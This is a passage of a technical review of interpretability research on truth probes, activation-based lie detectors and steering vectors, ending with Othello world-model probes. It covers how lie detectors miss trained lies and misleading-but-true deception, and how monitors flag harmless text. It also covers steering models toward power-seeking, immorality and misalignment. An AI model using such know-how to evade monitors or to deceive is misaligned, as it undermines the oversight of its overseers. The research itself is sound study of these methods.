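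The methods disagree because they treat variation within each group differently. The two honest activations differ by (−1, 1, 1), and so do the two dishonest ones. The probe's vector, (5, 4, 1), is perpendicular to that difference, so moving an activation along (−1, 1, 1) doesn't change its probe score. It does change the difference-in-means score, and the new activation lies far out in that direction. Four examples are too few to show which classification is right.

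*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that difference-in-means classifiers return a distance from a boundary, and that passing this distance through σ only makes it look like a probability. A score of 5 is therefore not a degree of confidence either. A single axis also has no separate position for statements that are neither true nor false. In the paper's experiments, such a probe gave some of these statements scores typical of confidently true or confidently false ones.

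### Searching for truth without labels

Labels restrict a probe to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by relying on logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No", which should remove the difference between the two words themselves. A probe then assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two texts are true, and training minimises

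[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and the first term penalizes any deviation from this. The second penalizes assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Choosing the answer that the model rated more probable, after correcting for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also added wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at 83.8%. However, the models behaved much the same when the added answers were right, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

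The CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "Yes". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the better result, so accuracy could not fall below 50%.

The consistency requirement probably adds little. Taking the first principal component of the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations, without that requirement, gave 70.1%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) then proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth. For any yes-no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can compute h or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the unsupervised methods, including PCA,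 did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA separated the two words instead, and many CCS runs did so perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains more generally that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

LAT is open to the same objection, since it too looks for the direction of greatest variation. Zou and colleagues reported that LAT averaged 82% across six tasks, compared with 69% for CCS, using DeBERTa, an older model. That comparison doesn't isolate the fitting method, because LAT also used its own templates and read the token that names the concept. PCA will find the intended concept if the template makes it the most prominent difference between passages, so much of LAT's success depends on the prompt.

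### The TruthfulQA readings

Zou and colleagues computed the vectors behind their TruthfulQA result from three small sets of examples: fifty science questions, five question-answer pairs written by a model, and the test's six sample questions. The table compares readings along these vectors with the standard method, which picks the most probable answer, and with ratings in words. All figures are percentages of correct choices.

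| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat, 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Rating in words | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| Reading, vector from science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| Reading, vector from model-written pairs | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| Reading, vector from sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

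Surprisingly, such small and different sets of examples gave similar results. The advantage over simply asking the model varies more. It is more than 20 points for the smallest model, about 7 to 11 for the largest, and at most 4 for the middle one, where one set of examples did slightly worse than asking.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reproduced the TruthfulQA readings with one of the example sets, getting 57.9%, 54.3% and 69.4% for the three model sizes. It also matched most of the readings on ordinary question sets. The exception was RACE, a reading-comprehension test, where the largest base model reached 62.7%, compared with 72.1% in the original paper.

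### A lie detector and an immorality indicator

Reading vectors for functions can score text as the model writes it. The honesty vector distinguished held-out examples of the two prompts with over 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector from such vectors by negating the honesty score at each token and summing the results over the middle 20 layers. They tested it in scenes that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. The detector responded more strongly when a model playing a murderer told the police it had acted in self-defence than when a model playing a student admitted to copying homework.

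It also responded in the story of the student who had thrown out the gradebook. In the version where the model reported the D-minus, another grade had been nearly as likely. At the token for the grade, the model gave D a probability of 39.8%, C 37.3%, B 11.6% and A 11.3%. So a model can answer honestly in one sample when it would have lied in many others, and a score from its activations might reveal this when the text does not.

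But the detector also responded to the phrase "say that I did better" in a sentence where the model explained why it should not lie. Zou and colleagues took this to mean that the detector detects thoughts about lying as well as lies. It might equally be responding to the topic of lying. They reported the scenarios as demonstrations and left a full evaluation to later work.

Their indicator for immorality had a similar fault. It activated when a model considered threatening children with a gun for money, as intended, but also when the words "use the gun" appeared in harmless outputs. They suggested that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour and that the indicator may not reliably track intent. This is a serious limitation for monitoring, because a model helping to write a novel could be flagged in the same way as one planning a robbery.

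### Four tests of a direction

High accuracy on labelled examples shows only that a direction correlates with a concept. Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of experiment to find out more.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept in new texts from their scores | The direction goes along with the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or weakens the activity along the direction and compares the output with a baseline | The direction affects behaviour |
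| Termination | Removes the activity along the direction and measures the loss of performance | The activity is necessary |
| Recovery | Removes the concept entirely, then restores only this activity | The activity is sufficient |

They applied the first three to utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. They used the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat and pairs of short scenarios, one better than the other. They compared five ways of getting a direction: PCA; the difference between the centres of two clusters found without labels; the difference in means; logistic regression; and the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. They then used a separate program to check whether the first continuation was more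 positive.

Logistic regression was the most accurate classifier, but adding or subtracting its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The love-minus-hate vector classified well and changed the text, yet removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The difference in means did best overall, and PCA and clustering also did well on all three tests.

The worked example suggests how an accurate probe can fail when used to edit activations. The probe (5, 4, 1) separated the groups perfectly because it compensated for variation within them, so it points in a different direction from (2, 1, 0), the change that would turn a dishonest activation into its honest partner. If we remove each activation's component along (2, 1, 0), the honest activations become identical to their dishonest partners. If we instead remove the component along (5, 4, 1), the group averages still differ, and a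 new probe can classify three of the four activations correctly.

That leftover information also weakens termination as a test. If the model stores a concept along several directions, removing one may not reduce performance even though the model normally uses that direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues, partly for this reason, that deleting a single direction does not test necessity.

### Control tasks

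A supervised probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. If activations preserve the identity of each word, a flexible enough probe can memorise a label for every word, and its accuracy then reveals little about what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Since ELMo cannot represent such an arbitrary rule, a probe can do well only by memorising it. They defined

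selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Despite its similar accuracy on the real task, the network could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model represents something. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was 5.4 points more selective.

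The problem persists in current work. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data well, but 426 of them had memorised it. On new examples, the correct token was among their top ten predictions less than 10% of the time. In *Refit the Probe*, by contrast, probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, while those trained on the real labels were nearly perfect on most tasks.

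High selectivity does not show that a probe has found a concept like truth, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it as a sign that the activations encode the target property. Control tasks rule out memorisation, but they cannot show which of two properties a probe has found if both are present in the activations and both fit the labels. For example, a probe for "commonly believed" could be just as selective as a probe for "true".

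### From a truth reading to an accusation of dishonesty

A model's false statement can express a mistaken belief, which is a failure of capability, or contradict what the model believes, which is dishonesty. Zou and colleagues inferred dishonesty on TruthfulQA when the correct answer scored highest along a truthfulness vector but the model gave a different one. They suggested that larger models may be less honest, because ratings in words improve with size in the table above while the standard scores do not.

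The inference holds only if the vector tracks what the model represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list other properties that would fit the labels about as well, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by most Westerners". More data may not help, because researchers can train only on sentences they can label confidently, and these tend to be widely accepted and easy to look up.

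TruthfulQA provides some evidence against the crudest alternative, that the vector tracks how popular a claim is. Its questions are ones on which a popular belief is false, so such a vector should favour the misconception and do badly, but the readings did well. A vector for what a textbook or a careful expert would write would also do well, though, and Farquhar and colleagues found signs of something like this. The unsupervised probes they used on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, were more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt first told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. A reading of the model's own belief shouldn't depend on such an instruction.

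Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes could handle negation. They trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from the activations of a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. These probes classified statements about scientific facts with 81 to 83% accuracy, although they had been trained on other topics. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. Probes that ignored negation would have scored about 18%, so these probes were detecting something between the truth of a sentence and how well its words go together. Adding the facts without negation and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60%.

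Linear probes on later models do better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions in capable models but not in weaker ones. According to the paper, its probes probably capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept.

A probe may also read the opinion of somebody in the text. Farquhar and colleagues added a character called Alice to their film-review prompts, described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was favourable. The probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, which would have been enough to predict her opinion. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt didn't state her answer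 to the final question. Nearly half of the CCS runs still predicted the answer she would have given, though PCA mostly predicted the correct one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the difficulty to persist, because a model that predicts text by many authors benefits from representing what each of them believes, and those beliefs are about as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not report what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The accurate forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes, and he invests according to his own view. They argue that a reading counts as the model's belief only if the model uses the pattern in doing its task and the pattern can be wrong, and accuracy alone does not establish either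 condition.

Calling a model dishonest therefore requires independent evidence of what it believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as what the model consistently answers as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper sampled five answers to each question and discarded the question if the answers disagreed with the truth. It counts a model as lying if the model contradicts a default belief while playing a role. By this standard, most of the gap on TruthfulQA remains unclassified, because Zou and colleagues did not establish what the models would consistently assert.

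*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. As evidence for the probes, it reports that a probe for falsehoods that people of a past era believed is nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. The two probes therefore probably measure different things, but unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, so the result doesn't show what the truth probe measures.

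A more direct test is to train models to lie about beliefs that researchers have already verified. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) did this with 13 models and found that probes that worked on prompted lies were much less accurate on these trained lies. A probe can also indicate honesty when a model is being deceptive. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which a detector of false statements is not designed to catch.

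## How is a disposition edited through a model's activations?

To edit a disposition, researchers change the model's activation at one or more layers and let the remaining layers continue from the changed numbers. They choose both the form of the edit, which is the rule that turns the old activation into the new one, and the estimator, which is the procedure that produces the vector in the rule. Hewitt (2026) draws on this distinction in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. It matters because it is easy to blame the form of an edit for problems with the estimated vector. In the utility experiment, for example, Zou and colleagues used addition throughout, so the vectors' unequal effects on the text came from how they had been estimated.

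### Three operations

The table shows the three forms of edit that Zou and colleagues used. In it, a is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. The function sign(t) is 1 when t is positive and −1 when it is negative. The last two columns continue the worked example, with a = (1, 3, 2), v = (2, 1, 0) and α = 1. Before the edit, a scores 5 along v, compared with an average of 8.5 for the honest examples and 3.5 for the dishonest ones.

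| Operation | New activation | Worked example | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | a + αv | (3, 4, 2) | 10 |
| Signed addition | a + α sign(a · v) v | (3, 4, 2) | 10 |
| Projection | a − [(a · v) / (v · v)] v | (−1, 2, 2) | 0 |

Addition raises the score by α(v · v), which is 5α here. A strength of 0.7 would bring the score exactly to the honest mean, and a strength of 1 takes it past. But the edited activation (3, 4, 2) still looks unlike the honest examples, (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), because the edit moved it only along v. *Why Steering Works* (ACL 2026) offers a similar explanation for the side effects of strong edits. In its account, moving activations along a concept's direction makes the model favour the concept, and text quality falls mainly when the edit moves activations outside the region from which the model can write valid text.

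Signed addition is meant to amplify a tendency by pushing an activation further in the direction it already leans. The formula as written divides activations at a score of zero. All four examples in the toy case have positive scores, so the rule adds v to the honest and dishonest ones alike. To drive the two groups apart, we would have to replace sign(a · v) with sign(a · v − 6), since 6 is the midpoint between the group means. The activation (1, 3, 2) scores 5, just on the dishonest side, so this version would lower its score to 0.

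Projection removes the activation's whole component along v. In the example (a · v) / (v · v) is 5/5, so the rule subtracts exactly one copy of v and leaves a score of 0. This is well below the dishonest mean of 3.5. Removing a direction is therefore not the same as making the model neutral about the concept. After projection every activation scores 0, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish honest from dishonest cases, but the value they all now share may itself look like strong dishonesty. One can avoid this by moving every activation to the midpoint instead:

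a′ = a + [(6 − a · v) / (v · v)] v

For (1, 3, 2) this gives (1.4, 3.2, 2), which scores 6. It erases the same distinction without the bias toward one side.

### Where to edit, and how strongly

A researcher also has to choose which layers and token positions to edit, and how strongly. If several layers are edited together, a change at layer 10 alters what layer 11 computes, so a vector prepared for the unedited layer 11 may no longer suit it. For vectors computed separately for each input, Zou and colleagues handled this by editing the earliest layer first, then recomputing the vector for the next layer before editing it, and so on through the model.

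In their simplest demonstration, they added or subtracted the honesty reading vector. Asked for a fact about the world, the model correctly said Mount Everest was the highest mountain. With the vector subtracted, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. When the prompt told it to lie, it did, and adding the vector brought back the right answer. They reported that adding the vector worked in all their cases.

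Changing the strength at which a vector is added can change which behaviour it produces, not only how much. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steered toward a different task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated third. One objection is that he designed these vectors to behave strangely, and a difference in means might not. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to say precisely what makes a vector natural. His results don't show that ordinary steering vectors change their meaning with strength, but they do show that the model's later layers allow it, so a test at one strength can't replace tests at others.

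### Estimating a fixed steering vector

The estimator that takes the least compute is activation addition, or ActAdd, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023. It runs the model on one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracts one activation from the other. The love-minus-hate vector in the utility experiment was an ActAdd vector. With only one pair, the result also includes the effects of any other differences between the prompts, such as their length or the other associations of their words.

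Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs to reduce this problem. Nina Rimsky and colleagues, who developed it, wrote questions with two lettered answers, one showing a behaviour such as flattery and one not. They attached each answer to the question in turn and recorded the activation at the answer's letter. For n questions, the steering vector is

v = [(a₁⁺ − a₁⁻) + (a₂⁺ − a₂⁻) + … + (aₙ⁺ − aₙ⁻)] / n

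where aᵢ⁺ is the activation with the answer that shows the behaviour and aᵢ⁻ the activation with the other. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is the difference in means under another name. In the worked example it gives (2, 1, 0) again. Persona vectors, which target character traits, are also differences in means.

Inference-time intervention works at a finer scale. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which computes its own output before the layer combines them. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on every head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and found heads whose probes were right up to 83.3% of the time. They kept the heads with the best probes and shifted the output z of each by

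z′ = z + ασθ

where θ is a direction of length 1 running from false answers to true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along θ. Multiplying by σ keeps the shift in proportion to the head's normal variation. The rest of the model is left alone, which should limit the damage to unrelated abilities.

The method's weak point is the choice of heads. A head's output may correlate with truth, as an accurate probe shows, but still have little influence on what the model writes. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) selects heads by influence instead. It uses contrasting inputs and responses to measure how much of the contrast passes through each component, then steers the components that carry most of it. In tests on refusal, flattery and writing style in three language models, this consistently worked better than choosing by probe when only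 a few heads were steered. Causal tests are therefore better than correlational ones for choosing where to edit, as well as for choosing the direction of the edit.

All these estimators take the vector from activations that the model produces anyway. The alternative is to treat the coordinates of v as adjustable numbers, keep the model's weights fixed, and use gradient descent to find the v that makes the wanted responses most probable. Hewitt's objective has two parts, which in outline are

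−log P(wanted response | prompt, v) + λ × KL

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the edited model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how heavily this change is penalised. Hewitt argues that vectors found in this way steer better than differences in means, with less loss of quality and less interference between tasks. This is to be expected, since the training optimises the output directly. But there is less reason to think that such a vector describes anything in the model, because gradient descent can arrive at any vector that produces the right words. A difference in means at least records how activations differ between two kinds of text.

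Comparisons between estimators are also less settled than individual papers suggest. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) criticized the lack of consistent evaluation across tasks and datasets, so they tested methods on both multiple-choice questions and open-ended text generation.

### Vectors that depend on the input

A fixed steering vector pushes every activation the same way whatever the text is about. Zou and colleagues suspected that this limits it, because the change that makes an answer about medicine more truthful may not be the change that an answer about history needs. They therefore proposed the contrast vector, which the model computes afresh for each input x:

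c(x) = a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)

Here x⁺ is the input with an instruction such as "Give a truthful answer", and x⁻ is the same input with "Give an untruthful answer". The researcher adds c(x) to the activation for the plain input. The edit is still an addition, but the estimator now runs every time the model does. Each answer needs three passes, one for each of the two prompts and one for the edited text, and with the layer-by-layer procedure the total computation is more than three times that of ordinary use.

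### Writing the edit into the weights

Low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA, trains the model to produce the edited activations by itself. Zou and colleagues attached a small adapter to the weight matrices of attention layers. If W is such a matrix, with d rows and d columns, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. The product BA is a matrix of rank at most r, meaning that everything it adds to a layer's output lies in a space of at most r dimensions. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has about 65,000 adjustable numbers and W has 16.8 million. Training changes only A and B.

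Each training step takes an instruction and a response from an ordinary instruction-following dataset, and proceeds as follows.

1. The original model runs on the pair three times, with a neutral template, a positive one and a negative one. This yields the activation a(x) and the contrast vector c(x) at each target layer.
2. The researcher sets a target activation, t = a(x) + αc(x) + βv, where v is an optional reading vector.
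3. The adapted model runs on the neutral version and produces an activation a′(x).
4. The loss is the length of a′(x) − t, added up over the target layers. A mask sets the positions before the response to zero, so only the response counts.
5. Gradient descent adjusts A and B to reduce the loss.

Suppose the original model produces the activation (1, 3, 2), the contrast vector is (2, 1, 0), α is 1 and β is 0, so the target is (3, 4, 2). An adapted model that produces (2, 3, 2) misses the target by (−1, −1, 0), which adds √2, or about 1.41, to the loss. The loss is computed from activations, not from the words of the response. Training needs only a pair of prompts that call for honesty and dishonesty, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would need examples of honest answers. After training, the developer adds BA to W permanently, and the edited model takes no more computation to run than the original.

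Other methods make the distinction between editing activations and editing weights even less sharp. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies a difference in means to weights. The method fine-tunes one copy of a model toward a behaviour and another toward the opposite, subtracts the second set of weight changes from the first, and adds or removes the result. The paper uses this to reduce flattery and to induce misalignment. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should analyse steering in the same framework as fine-tuning and other ways of adapting a model. In support of this view, adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at every position has the same effect as adding a constant to one layer's output, and a developer could store that constant with the weights.

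### Results on truthfulness

Zou and colleagues tested four of these methods on TruthfulQA with the standard scoring. They took the reading vectors and the LoRRA training texts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, to keep the test questions out of the estimation. Their version of ActAdd used the difference between the activations for the truthful and untruthful prompts at the last token, which worked better than the original. All figures are percentages of correct choices.

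| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat, 7 billion parameters | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The fixed vectors raised the standard score by 3 to 7 points, and the contrast vector raised it by 17 to 18. LoRRA kept roughly two-thirds of the contrast vector's gain with almost no extra computation at run time. The contrast vector brought the larger model's standard score to within a fraction of a point of its best truthfulness reading, 54.2%. The smaller model's score remained 11 points below its best reading.

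Telling the models to be truthful in the prompt did not raise the standard score, but the contrast vector did, even though it comes from the same kind of instruction. This may be because the instruction moves the activations in a useful direction but not far enough, and subtracting the activations produced by the opposite instruction and adding the difference moves them further.

Zou and colleagues took the results as further evidence that the models had been dishonest. They argued that pushing the models toward honesty brought out answers the models already represented as true. As with the readings, though, the edit may instead have pushed the models toward what a textbook would say. Distinguishing these explanations would require questions on which the model's belief differs from the textbook answer.

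### Results in games

Testing a model's decisions comes closer to measuring a disposition. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark consists of text-based games in which the player chooses actions, and it scores the player's reward, power and immoral acts. Zou and colleagues used LoRRA, again training on Alpaca text, to push two models toward power-seeking and immorality ("toward" in the table) or away from them ("away"), and averaged the results over 30 games.

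| Model and edit | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, toward | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7 billion, no edit | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7 billion, away | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13 billion, toward | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13 billion, no edit | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13 billion, away | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Pushing the activations away from the two traits lowered the power and immorality scores by 4 to 7%. The smaller model's reward stayed about the same and the larger one's rose by 1.1 points, so worse play does not explain the better behaviour. The training text had nothing to do with the games, so the edit also worked in a new kind of situation.

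The reductions are modest, however, and a model that scores 92.4 for immorality still has the disposition. The effects were also uneven. Pushing the larger model toward the traits changed its power score by 0.1 and its immorality score by 1.0, which is too little to count as control without a measure of the variation between runs. The same push on the smaller model raised immorality by almost 10% and lowered reward by 2.7 points.

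### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it by gradient descent. Qwen had a disposition to repeat the same few lines of reasoning in a loop. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, that share fell to 33.1%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

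In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged Qwen's activations over the productive texts and over the looping texts, then scaled the difference in means to length 1 to get a loop direction u.

Astra then turned to the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. An MLP first computes a number hⱼ for each of its neurons, 3,584 per layer in this model, and its output is the weighted sum

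h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

where wⱼ is a fixed vector, one column of the layer's last weight matrix. Astra changed columns by the rule

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

With α = 1, this is projection applied to a column of weights instead of an activation, so the neuron can no longer write anything along the loop direction u. With α = 6, a neuron that used to add 1 unit of u now adds −5, so it pushes the model out of loops whenever it is active. On practice problems, editing every column with α = 1 raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. Astra settled on α = 6 for only the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping, which gave 55%. A random direction in place of u gave 12.5%, so most of the gain depended on the choice of direction.

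Takehi and colleagues presented this as the beginning of a new way of programming, in which language models reason about weights and rewrite them directly. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, replied that it was activation steering. If sⱼ = −α(u · wⱼ) for the edited columns and 0 for the rest, the edited layer adds to its usual output

(s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + s₃h₃ + …)u

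This is a push along the fixed direction u, with a strength that depends linearly on the neurons' current activity. The edit can keep this form and the same u while using a better s, the vector that determines the strength. Wang and colleagues trained this "sensing vector" and improved on Astra's edit. Barry found s with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, by requiring a strong push on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

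Astra's texts for finding u also seem to have been a good choice. Wang and colleagues found that its short synthetic examples gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own long answers did. Barry's results on mathematics also favor the synthetic examples. A direction from Qwen's answers scored 47.8% there, although it did slightly better on following instructions.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, added that Astra worked on Qwen by writing Python programs. In other experiments in the same report, Astra identified small networks by looking at their raw weights, so a reader of the summary could easily assume that it repaired Qwen that way too.

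Astra's edit raised Qwen's mathematics score by stopping the model from looping, which had been hiding an ability it already had. *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (Novaknown, 2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52% under the same token limit with its long-form "thinking" mode off, as it normally is. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The Qwen edit is still one of the clearer successes in editing a disposition, because the share of correctly followed instructions on another test, IFEval, rose from 21.0% to 62.3% even though Astra had tuned the edit on mathematics.

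### Single neurons as steering vectors

Steering vectors can also be taken from the sum h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …, since each wⱼ is a vector that the model already adds to its own residual stream, at a strength hⱼ that depends on the text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". They chose neurons based on which passages activate them and what the neurons contribute to the output, then added those neurons' output vectors to the activations of open-weight models. This steered the models about as well as vectors from trained methods, and it required no labelled examples. However, a person, or in some of these experiments a Claude agent, still has to find the right neuron among hundreds of thousands.

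The result is surprising given superposition, which had led most researchers to give up on single neurons because each one responds to many unrelated things. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), examines what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For steering, only the output matters, because the researcher adds the vector regardless of what would normally activate the neuron. The post also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers have some choice in where to add it.

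A much larger experiment shows how far a single neuron can move a model. The *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B. Its makers pushed each neuron's output vector up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?", using the edit

a′ = a ± α(r / |w|)w

where r is the typical length of a residual stream vector at that layer. They began at α = 1.25, a push longer than the activation itself, and reduced it if the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said that it was someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7 made it introduce itself as a smallpox virus.

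Most of these neurons probably have no special connection with identity. The pushes are very large, another language model labelled the replies, and the method includes no comparison with random vectors of the same length, the control that Astra ran on Qwen. When 580 of the clear cases were repeated with the prompts grouped differently, 536 came out the same. All the replies answer a single question, so they don't show whether a neuron that makes the model answer as a virus would change its behaviour on other prompts.

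## What is the evidence that high-level concepts are encoded linearly?

Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations can change its output even if the vector matches nothing the model normally represents. Better evidence for linear encoding comes from experiments that find a direction for one concept and test it on new examples. Some of these experiments show only that the concept can be decoded from the activations, while others also show that the model uses the direction to produce its output.

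### The board in an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on an 8-by-8 board, flipping any line of the opponent's pieces they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained probes to tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes that were small neural networks had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a model with random weights, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). The model therefore seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

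In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but with the "mine" and "yours" labels described earlier, which depend on whose turn it is. The table shows percent accuracy at four of the eight depths they tested.

| Probe | First depth | Second | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
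| Neural network, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game scored 61.8%.

The labels matter because a linear probe cannot compute the product of two features. Let m be 1 for a piece of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let t be 1 on odd turns and −1 on even ones. A piece is black when mt = 1 and white when mt = −1. Suppose the model stores m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe can then compute only αm + βt + c. The two black cases, where (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), have an average score of c, and so do the two white cases, so no threshold can separate black from white. A neural network can compute mt, so it succeeds. A linear probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest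 would average about 73% accuracy over a game, which is close to the result with black and white labels.

The result therefore depended on which concept was tested. The model seems to represent the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", so the poor result for "black" did not mean that the model's own features were nonlinear. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar accuracies for these labels, from 90.8 to 99.5%, and points out that legal moves depend only on whose piece is where.

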